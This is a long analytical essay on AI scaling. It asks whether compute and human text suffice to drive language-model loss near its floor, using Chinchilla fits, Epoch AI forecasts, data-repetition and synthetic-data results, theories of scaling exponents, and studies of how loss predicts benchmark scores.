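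Developers measure a model's loss on human text, where it always continues from something a person wrote. When the model writes a paper, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes, so errors can compound. If every token had a 0.01% chance of an error that ruined the paper, only 37% of 10,000-token papers would avoid one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, and that systems guided by a verifier may not behave this way.

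*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) explains that, in theory, errors shouldn't grow with length if the model can represent the true distribution. A growing body of experiments suggests that they do grow when it can't, so this objection depends on the same question as the one about the floor. The same arithmetic gave janus a reason for optimism, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes.

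A related objection is that the length of the finished paper is the wrong length to use. One reader compared a paper to an equation that describes nature, which is short but takes a long chain of thought to find. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* discusses tasks that take a model 16 hours and tens of millions of tokens, and suggests that models fail partly because these tasks take them far from anything they trained on. If the model had to pass as human over ten million tokens instead of ten thousand, training would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ FLOP under the Chinchilla law. But passing as human over that length is an absurd requirement for useful work, because people who work on long tasks also make mistakes and fix them.

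A model's papers could look right and still be wrong. Suppose a paper reports that a new compound melts at 143 °C. A model without a laboratory can write an equally plausible number, and a judge who has only the text could not tell that the measurement never took place. Even a model that had reached the irreducible loss would invent such numbers, because it is trained to match the distribution of papers, not the properties of the compound. Barnett argued that papers judged to be high quality and free of fraud presumably come from a process that does all the steps of real science. But a judge would have to repeat the experiment to know that, and the loss doesn't include the evidence from repeating it.

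When another reader pointed out that most science requires observing the world, Barnett agreed. He said his main aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, and he called the further step to transformative effects questionable. The method is therefore much more informative about mathematics and theory than about laboratory science.

Important papers go beyond earlier ones, so a model could match typical papers and still only repeat what is known. Barnett answered this objection by noting that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. The analogy gives little support, because a research result, unlike a poem, must be correct as well as new.

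His best answer about data was that he didn't have it. The Chinchilla law describes web text, and its constants may be different for scientific papers. One reader worried that companies had already used all the papers they could find. If so, adding other kinds of text might lower the average loss without making the model better at science.

**Later training.** The scaling law covers only pretraining, while the models that people use go through further training that rewards good answers. Barnett's method allows for this because it estimates only an upper limit. If developers find a more efficient way than scaling up imitation, the real requirement will be lower. He acknowledged that it could be so much lower that the approach would be "fairly useless". In 2023, a reader predicted that models would progress faster in code and mathematics than in other fields, because developers could cheaply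 change the training in those two to let a model act and learn from the result.

### What models do with far less compute

Suppose a leading model of 2026 used 10²⁶ FLOP in training, ten times as much as the largest run at the time of Barnett and Besiroglu's report. Its reducible loss would be 0.11 nats under the Chinchilla law, and it should pass as human for about 420 tokens, less than a page, with a judge ten times slower than ideal. Algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's baseline rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would have made compute 40 times more effective between 2022 and 2026. Even with that gain, 10³⁵ FLOP would be 25 million times the model's effective compute.

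People nevertheless give models work that runs far beyond a page. The 16-hour tasks in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* take tens of millions of tokens, and failure at that length would need no explanation if models stopped being useful after 420 tokens. Some of this work can also be checked without judging its style. Tests can check a program, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however odd the proof looks to a person.

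This evidence is compatible with an upper limit of 10³⁵ FLOP, but it suggests that the limit is very loose, at least for work that a computer can check. Neither 10³⁵ FLOP nor Liu's 200 years of GDP is a sound estimate of what human-level AI would require. The evidence also doesn't show that scaling alone is enough, because the models had better training recipes, reinforcement learning and time to reason. It is consistent with Liu's narrower claim that developers would have to add something to a scaled-up GPT.

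Success with less compute also can't confirm that 10³⁵ FLOP of imitation would suffice. To refute that claim, someone would have to spend that much compute on pretraining alone and find that the model's papers still didn't pass as human.

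## Are there enough compute and data to get close to the floor?

The largest training run with a public compute estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), used about a hundred-millionth of 10³⁵ FLOP. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database of models, puts the run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, an earlier record holder. The estimate includes fine-tuning, so pretraining alone probably took less. A larger run may exist, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models.

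Scaling in the narrow sense means using the same training recipe with more compute and data. How close it can get to the floor depends on how fast training runs can grow and whether there is enough text to train on.

### How large could a training run be by 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

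| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Present ways of connecting chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

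The latency limit exists because each training step needs the result of the one before. Adding chips lets a developer process more text per step, but past a certain amount the extra text barely improves the step. Beyond that amount, a larger run needs more steps and therefore more time.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the most likely constraint. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW at the same efficiency and duration. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times longer. Together these changes would divide the power needed by 24, to about 6 GW. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later projected that the largest runs of 2030 would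 draw 4 to 16 GW.

The forecast has held up so far. It assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year. Starting from Llama 3.1 in July 2024, that rate gives about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Four more years at that rate would give 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Construction plans are also consistent with the forecast. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. The record computing capacity for a single site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that continues through 2028, one site could have enough capacity by the end of that year to complete a run of about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months.

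Growth in training compute could slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer after 2027. Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Once these developers use most of the world's AI compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total. Sales of new AI computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

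Money is a constraint too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and that this spending has been quadrupling each year. Four more years at that rate would raise it from $40 billion a year to $10 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged that growth would probably continue to 2030, but listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

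Developers may also choose not to train at the largest scale they can afford. Most of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to Kaplan's December article as quoted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A company that gets leading results from that much compute by using better methods has less reason to pay for a thousand times more.

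The disclosure changed at least one forecast. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) had projected pretraining runs of 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov lowered his guess for a large run in early 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because he now assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The same fourfold cut would reduce his 2030 projection to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

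### How many halvings does that buy?

The next table applies the Chinchilla law to these amounts of compute, as if every developer had kept the 2022 recipe. The losses assume the best balance of parameters and data under each fit. The token counts follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, original fit (nats) | Reducible loss, refit (nats) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
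| Largest known, 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.077 | 0.042 | 56 trillion |
| Feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.034 | 0.016 | 820 trillion |
| Top of the latency range | 10³² | 0.013 | 0.0053 | 18 quadrillion |
| Estimate for a paper that passes as human | 10³⁵ | 0.0045 | 0.0016 | 580 quadrillion |

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 210 times as much compute as the largest known run. That is enough for 1.2 halvings of the reducible loss under the original fit and 1.4 under the refit. Nesov's lower figure for 2030 would give less than one halving under either fit.

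The loss at which a research paper might pass as human, 0.0046 nats, would then still be almost three halvings away under the original fit and almost two under the refit. Three halvings would take 500,000 times the compute of the 2030 run. With the same hardware and duration, that would require 3 million GW. The United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023. If sales of computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and runs grew with them, reaching that compute would take about 14 years. If energy efficiency also kept improving by a factor of 1.28 a year, the run would by then need about 95,000 GW, or 200 times the US output of 2023.

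Under the refit, the training run would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, which would take 6,000 GW on 2030 hardware, or 13 times US electricity output. The run would also be twice as large as the most generous latency limit allows. New power stations wouldn't remove that limit. Developers would need either faster connections between chips or a change to the training recipe that lets them use more text per step.

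### The stock of human text

With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × (D/20) × D, so the number of tokens is

D = √(20C/6)

For C = 10³⁵, this gives 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The 10³⁵ figure comes from the original law's published constants, which imply more data per parameter at large scale and give about 4 × 10¹⁸ tokens.

There is far less text than that. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024, summarized by Longterm Wiki) that the stock of public human text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimate already accounts for training on the same text several times. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens for his projections to 2031, perhaps half of them text and the rest images, video and sound.

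A run of 10³⁵ FLOP would therefore need about 2,000 times the stock under the rule of thumb, and more than 13,000 times under the original constants. Under the refit, the smaller run of 2 × 10³² FLOP would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, more than 60 times the stock. In *Will scaling work*, Patel (2023) put the shortfall at five orders of magnitude. Patel counted only the high-quality text that seemed available at the time, and Meta soon trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a better estimate for the same target is three or four orders of magnitude.

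Under the Chinchilla law, a bigger model can make up for missing text only to a point, because the data term, B/D^β, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a fixed stock of text, the lowest loss this recipe can reach is therefore E + B/D^β. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.036 nats under the original fit and 0.011 under the refit. Even an infinitely large model trained on all usable text would leave a gap above E eight times the target under the original fit and more than twice the target under the refit.

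### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla experiments never repeated text, so D in the formula stands for both the number of tokens a model has seen and the number of tokens of unique text available. These numbers differ once the text runs out and training repeats it. A model trained on the same pages many times may start to memorize them, and its loss on new text can then rise.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, after which each further pass helped less. Their fitted formula converts k passes over U unique tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

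D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/15.4))]

Training for four passes over the same text is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and 39 passes are equivalent to about 15 times as much. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times as much. As *Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the finding, extra compute eventually helps more when used for more parameters than for more repetition, though the formula also gives diminishing returns to parameters when a model is too large for its data.

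The run that seems feasible by 2030 would need 820 trillion tokens, or about four passes over Nesov's 200 trillion. Repeating data therefore covers the next halving with little penalty. The halving after that would need 39 passes under the original fit, and that repeated text would be worth less than half as much as the same amount of new text.

Even if 200 trillion tokens were repeated endlessly, they would be equivalent to only 3.3 quadrillion unique tokens. With that much data, the data term is 0.019 nats under the original fit, about four times the target of 0.0046. Under the refit it is 0.0044, which leaves almost none of the target for the loss caused by the model's finite size. These figures are rough because they extend a formula from experiments with under a trillion training tokens to much larger scales.

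Nesov projects that a training run in 2030 would ideally use 2,000 trillion tokens, ten times what he thinks exists. He assumes sparse models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token and do best with more text per active parameter than dense models. He splits the shortfall evenly between making about three passes over the data and using about three times as many active parameters as would otherwise be best.

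Better training methods can get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. The usual approach, training larger models and making more passes over the data, eventually made the loss worse. They prevented this by making weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small, about 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. Together with larger models, these changes lowered the loss about as much as having five times as much data would.

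Kim and colleagues predicted that the gain would persist with larger amounts of text. Under the two Chinchilla fits, it would cut the data term by 37% to 45%. This is useful, but it comes from changing the training recipe, and a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would need thousands of times more text than is available.

### Can synthetic text lower the loss on human text?

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model that generates the text is as large as the one trained on it, generation adds about a third to the training compute, so producing enough text is not the main difficulty.

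The harder problem is whether model-generated text contains anything new. Suppose human text follows a distribution P and a model has learned a slightly different distribution, Q. A second model trained only on the first model's output can at best learn Q exactly. Its loss on human text is then the entropy of P plus the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the same as the first model's loss, so even an unlimited supply of such text would not lower the loss.

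Synthetic text can help when something more goes into making it, such as extra computation. A text may imply things that a model doesn't pick up in a single reading, and writing them out makes them easier to learn. Doing so lowered the loss in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, though not in Ruan and colleagues' experiments. Synthetic data can lower the loss on human text, at least when human text is scarce, but nobody has shown that it can make up for a thousandfold shortage.

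Synthetic data can also include information from outside the model. For example, a developer can have a model write many proofs and keep only those that a proof checker accepts. The remaining proofs carry information about which proofs are valid, which the model may not have had. But people publish mistakes, so training on correct proofs alone moves a model away from the distribution of human text. Its mathematics can improve while its loss on human text stays the same or rises. This hardly matters to someone who wants a capable system, but it is a problem for an argument that rests on approaching the floor for human text, because the most promising kind of synthetic data may not move a model toward that floor.

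Patel wrote in 2023 that models would not get "anywhere near that platonic irreducible loss" without synthetic data or self-play, in which models learn from their own attempts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him that data probably wouldn't be a constraint, because there were many sources of it and many ways to generate more. The calculations above support Patel's claim about the floor. Amodei could still be right that data won't limit progress, because models can improve without their loss on human text approaching its minimum.

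### Why are the exponents so small?

All these requirements are large because reducible loss falls only as about C^−0.15 or C^−0.18. If it fell as C^−0.5, halving it would take 4 times the compute instead of 49 to 90 times. Halving it four times, starting from the largest run of 2026, would then take about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is roughly what seems feasible for a single run by 2030. It therefore matters whether the small exponents come from the text itself or from how developers train models.

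**The dimension of the data.** Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on how many independent ways the data can vary, a number d. A network with N parameters in effect divides the space of possible inputs into about N regions and uses a simple approximation in each. In d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks only as N^(−1/d). For a smooth function and straight-line approximations, the error shrinks as the square of the width and the loss as the square of the error, so

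reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters corresponds to a dimension d of about 12. Halving the width of every region would then take 2¹², or 4,096, times as many regions. On this account, the data determine the dimension, but a method that found a representation of text with fewer dimensions that matter could have a larger exponent. The power law continues to the floor only if the function looks smooth, with the same d, at ever finer scales, which nobody has shown for language.

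**Skills learned in order of frequency.** Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), and that each skill takes up about the same number of parameters and lowers the loss by a similar amount when it is needed. A model that has learned the first n skills has extra loss only when it needs one of the others, whose frequencies add up to an amount roughly proportional to n^−a. Since n is proportional to the number of parameters, N, the extra loss falls as N^−a. With limited data, a model can learn a skill only after seeing enough examples of it, and the same reasoning gives an exponent of a/(a+1) for the amount of data.

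The simple version of the theory predicts that if the exponent for parameters is 0.34, the exponent for data should be 0.25. The original Chinchilla fit has 0.28, which is close. The refit has 0.37, which is larger than its exponent for parameters, and the simple version of the theory can't produce that. Other experiments suggest that rare skills aren't the only possible cause of power laws. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found power laws in models trained on random walks over graphs, even where the data had no power-law structure.

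Here too, the exponent comes from the data, so a better architecture wouldn't change it. Training on different text could change it by altering how often each skill comes up. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which carefully selecting examples made the loss fall faster than any power law. The loss curve continues to the floor if the skill frequencies keep following the same pattern. It would bend downward if the skills ran out, and flatten early if some were too rare to appear in any available text.

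**The statistics of language.** Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is the only one of the three that predicts an exponent from measurements of real text. They measured how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance and found exponents of 0.88 for the simple stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia. Their formula, γ/(2β), predicts that reducible loss falls with the amount of text, P, as P^−0.185 for the stories and P^−0.141 for Wikipedia. Halving it would take about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

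They expect many deep architectures to share these exponents and differ only in the constant in front. Better designs within this group would start from a lower loss but gain no more from each doubling of data. Simpler methods outside the group do worse, but other methods might do better. Convolutional networks, an older design that applies the same pattern detector at every position, learn some artificial languages from less data than transformers do. Whether any method has a similar advantage on human language is an open question.

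Their formula describes how loss falls all the way to the floor, provided the two statistical patterns continue at every distance between tokens. Their experiments covered only a small part of that range. With their largest data sets, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while leading models have context windows above 100,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia text, the pattern of correlations changed at around 32 tokens, and the prediction uses the slope before that change.

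These theories attribute the cause mostly to the data, as does *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) attributes more to the architecture. It argues that a transformer has to store far more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and produce a loss inversely proportional to layer width. Adding layers mostly averages out errors, which gives a loss inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth increase in proportion, the loss is proportional to N^(−1/3). In a third law, loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. Combining the two exponents of 1/3 gives a loss proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is compute. The exponent's size, about 0.17, is between those of the two Chinchilla fits.

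If this is right, a different architecture could raise the exponent, to 0.5 in the essay's most optimistic estimate. No one has demonstrated such an architecture at scale. The accounts disagree about how much a better method could help, but none gives a reason to expect larger exponents from the same method on the same kind of text.

There are therefore not enough compute and data for scaling in the narrow sense to get close to the floor, if "close" means 0.0046 nats. Compute and text probably suffice to halve the remaining gap about once more by 2030. A second halving would take another four or five years even if training runs kept pace with chip sales, and by then repeated text would be losing most of its value. Scaling of this kind could still produce human-level AI, but only if the missing abilities appear within the next halving or two.

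## Does lower loss reliably bring greater ability?

Compute and text may allow one or two more halvings of the reducible loss, so it matters how much a halving would improve ability. Researchers have studied this by training smaller models to different losses and giving them the same tests. Models trained on the same text get nearly equal scores when their losses are equal. Predicting how the score on a particular test will change as loss falls is much harder, and some scores don't improve until loss is quite low.

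### Equal loss, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and design. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each of these three models about every 43 billion tokens, gave the copies 12 tests, and plotted the scores against loss. On each test, the points from all three models fell on one curve. A small model trained for a long time scored the same as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal. Another 28 models with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters gave the same result.

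Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores rose.

Du and colleagues describe such an ability with a threshold, η. Above η the score, measured from the level of guessing, is zero, and below η it rises as loss falls. For a fixed amount of data, with loss equal to L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, the smallest model that has the ability has

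N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. What matters is how far the threshold is above the floor. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, an ability whose threshold is 0.01 nats above the floor needs about 870 times as many parameters as one whose threshold is 0.1 nats above it. If the threshold is below the floor, no model of any size gets the ability from that data.

The agreement between models, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*, depends on the training text. They cite a 2025 study in which it held across changes in size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Comparisons between different companies' models don't meet this condition, and neither do comparisons of one company's models over several years if it has changed its training text.

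### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Many reports describe "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's 100-token task, where one bad token ruins the result. If a task takes 50 steps and a model's loss on each is ℓ, the model completes the task with probability e^(−50ℓ), provided errors are independent. The loss halves with each row of the table.

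| Loss per step (nats) | Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of 50 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 85.2% | 7.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.08 | 92.3% | 3.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.04 | 96.1% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, roughly halving from row to row, but the share of completed tasks rises from almost nothing to more than half within four halvings. The first model completes only about one task in 3,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. A test with too few problems can therefore fail to detect a weak ability.

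Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3-family models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, scores on problems with longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers counted wrong characters instead, the same answers improved steadily. With enough test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on perfect answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. Under such a rule, as Stanford HAI explains, a sum that is off by one digit scores no better than one that is off by a billion.

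This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly cares about the last column of the table. They could forecast it from accuracy per step, but only if they knew the steps and could score each one, which is feasible for arithmetic and much harder for a research project.

Du and colleagues also found a jump that remained when models got partial credit. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the right answer, and using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. By both measures, the models did no better than guessing until loss reached the same threshold.

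The Brier score did improve before that point, but this was because the models became less confident in their guesses. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a randomly chosen one has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even if neither can tell which option is right. This may also explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw when they rescored multiple-choice tests with the Brier score.

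Other work also suggests that some jumps are real. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that results can have two peaks across random seeds, because some training runs of the same model acquire an ability while others don't. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even when they are tracked with continuous internal measures. Harsh scoring probably explains most, but not all, of the jumps in the early reports.

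### Why single scores are hard to predict

Results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why, using five families of models. They first measured the log probability that a model gives to the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

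Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 40% probability. If the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, each has 20% and the model answers correctly. If all 60% is on one wrong option, the model chooses that option and gets the question wrong. Loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale on every question.

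Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's, which used more answer choices.

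Even the choice of text for measuring loss mattered. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama seemed to need a smaller drop in loss than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, to reach the same score on a test of questions about conversations. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to need the smaller drop.

Some of this irregularity probably comes from how the experiments are run. In their 2026 paper, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't see a scaling law even for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256. Noise in training also affects test scores, so a study that tries too few combinations may miss a real trend.

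A large experiment at Apple is the best evidence that scores can be predictable. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues did 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They found that on twelve common tests, accuracy Q (adjusted for guessing) followed a simple law in training compute C:

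−log Q = A/C^α

The 50-step example has the same form because −log Q, where Q is the completion rate, is 50 times the loss per step. If that loss falls as a power of compute, −log Q does too.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. They compared it with the usual method, which first predicts loss from compute and then predicts the score from loss. The direct law's average relative error was about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for the two versions of the usual method, in which errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score and grow.

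Loss may still be a good guide to ability. In the same experiments, measured scores followed measured loss closely. With a fixed training recipe, compute largely determines loss, so predicting loss first and then scores adds a source of error and little information. Loss is more useful when the recipe changes, because the same amount of compute then produces a different loss and the old compute law no longer applies.

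The direct law was also less accurate on hard tests than on easy ones. In a separate comparison, its predictions were off by about 10% on GSM8K and 13% on a programming test. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on mathematics and code.

### What average loss leaves out

A single loss figure covers very different kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds, from Wikipedia articles about visual arts to individual programming languages and Reddit forums. They trained six models with a billion parameters each, on different corpora. One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that partly overlapped with it, which correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability would have scored 10.8 on both. Differences like this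 can come from how the papers were converted into plain text, and they are weak evidence of how well the model understands the science.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss, so a model can lower its average loss by getting slightly better at predicting them. They warn that lower loss on some kind of writing may not mean more of the skill that its writers value.

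Test scores have a similar weakness. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on up to four corpora and measured how closely each corpus's word frequencies matched those of ten tests. On every test, the corpora that matched better produced higher scores. Educational web pages were best for school science questions, while the more ordinary pages of C4 were best for questions about everyday physical situations.

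They then kept only the documents from one corpus that best matched seven tests. Scores on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in the match. The average score on four other tests showed no such trend. A higher score may therefore mean that the training text resembled the test more closely, without any broader gain in ability.

Generic loss can be a poor guide to ability when comparing finished models that were trained differently. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web pages and compared this with the ranking on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

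Next, they had the models predict the tokens of worked solutions that three strong open-weight models had written for the test problems. From these predictions they calculated 80 statistics, such as how often a model's first guess was right on rare tokens. A weighted combination of the statistics, tuned on other tests, raised the correlation to 0.81. A weighted loss on worked solutions reached a correlation of only 0.33, so measuring loss on relevant text wasn't enough by itself.

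Part of the reason is that these models had different post-training, which can change scores without changing pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. But even during pretraining, averaging the loss over tokens seems to discard useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tests, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

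### Errors that scaling can't remove

Some errors remain however low the reducible loss gets, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives each task a reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone reads the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose a patient could have any of eight equally likely diseases, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the symptoms in the prompt narrow these down to two. The prompt removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is two thirds. Scaling can help a model learn which two diseases fit the symptoms, but even the best possible model or the best doctor would still have to guess between them.

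A blood test might decide between the two diseases. Majumdar calls this missing information the resolvable gap, which developers can close with better prompts, document searches or tools. The remaining uncertainty is the subjective gap, which no further fact would settle, as with the choice between two good endings for a story. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have neither gap. The two gaps, averaged over all the tasks in the training data, make up the irreducible loss.

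The ceiling is sound, since it follows from the standard theorem that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't contain. But it limits ability less than the word "reliability" suggests, because it measures how well an output can match one reference answer. A novelist given the same prompt wouldn't reproduce the reference story either, so a low ceiling doesn't stop a model from writing as well as a novelist. Majumdar accepts a version of this point for code, where any program that passes the tests should count as correct. In science, the missing information is often a measurement that no one has made, like the melting point in the earlier example.

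As evidence, Majumdar compares the best published scores on several kinds of benchmark. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores, those scores are nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models also have similar scores, but well below the maximum. Subjective gaps would produce this pattern, but so would strict judges or weaknesses shared by the leading models. Majumdar acknowledges that no one can observe the ceilings directly.

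The paper also argues that long outputs fall further below the ceiling, because each error makes later ones more likely. The proof assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier mistake, which is close to the assumption Miranda criticized in the error-compounding argument. But Majumdar shows that a checker that corrects mistakes along the way slows the decline. Such a checker should work better for code, where most errors show up near where they occur, than for poetry, where the quality of a line may depend on lines not yet written.

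### Forecasting abilities that no model has yet

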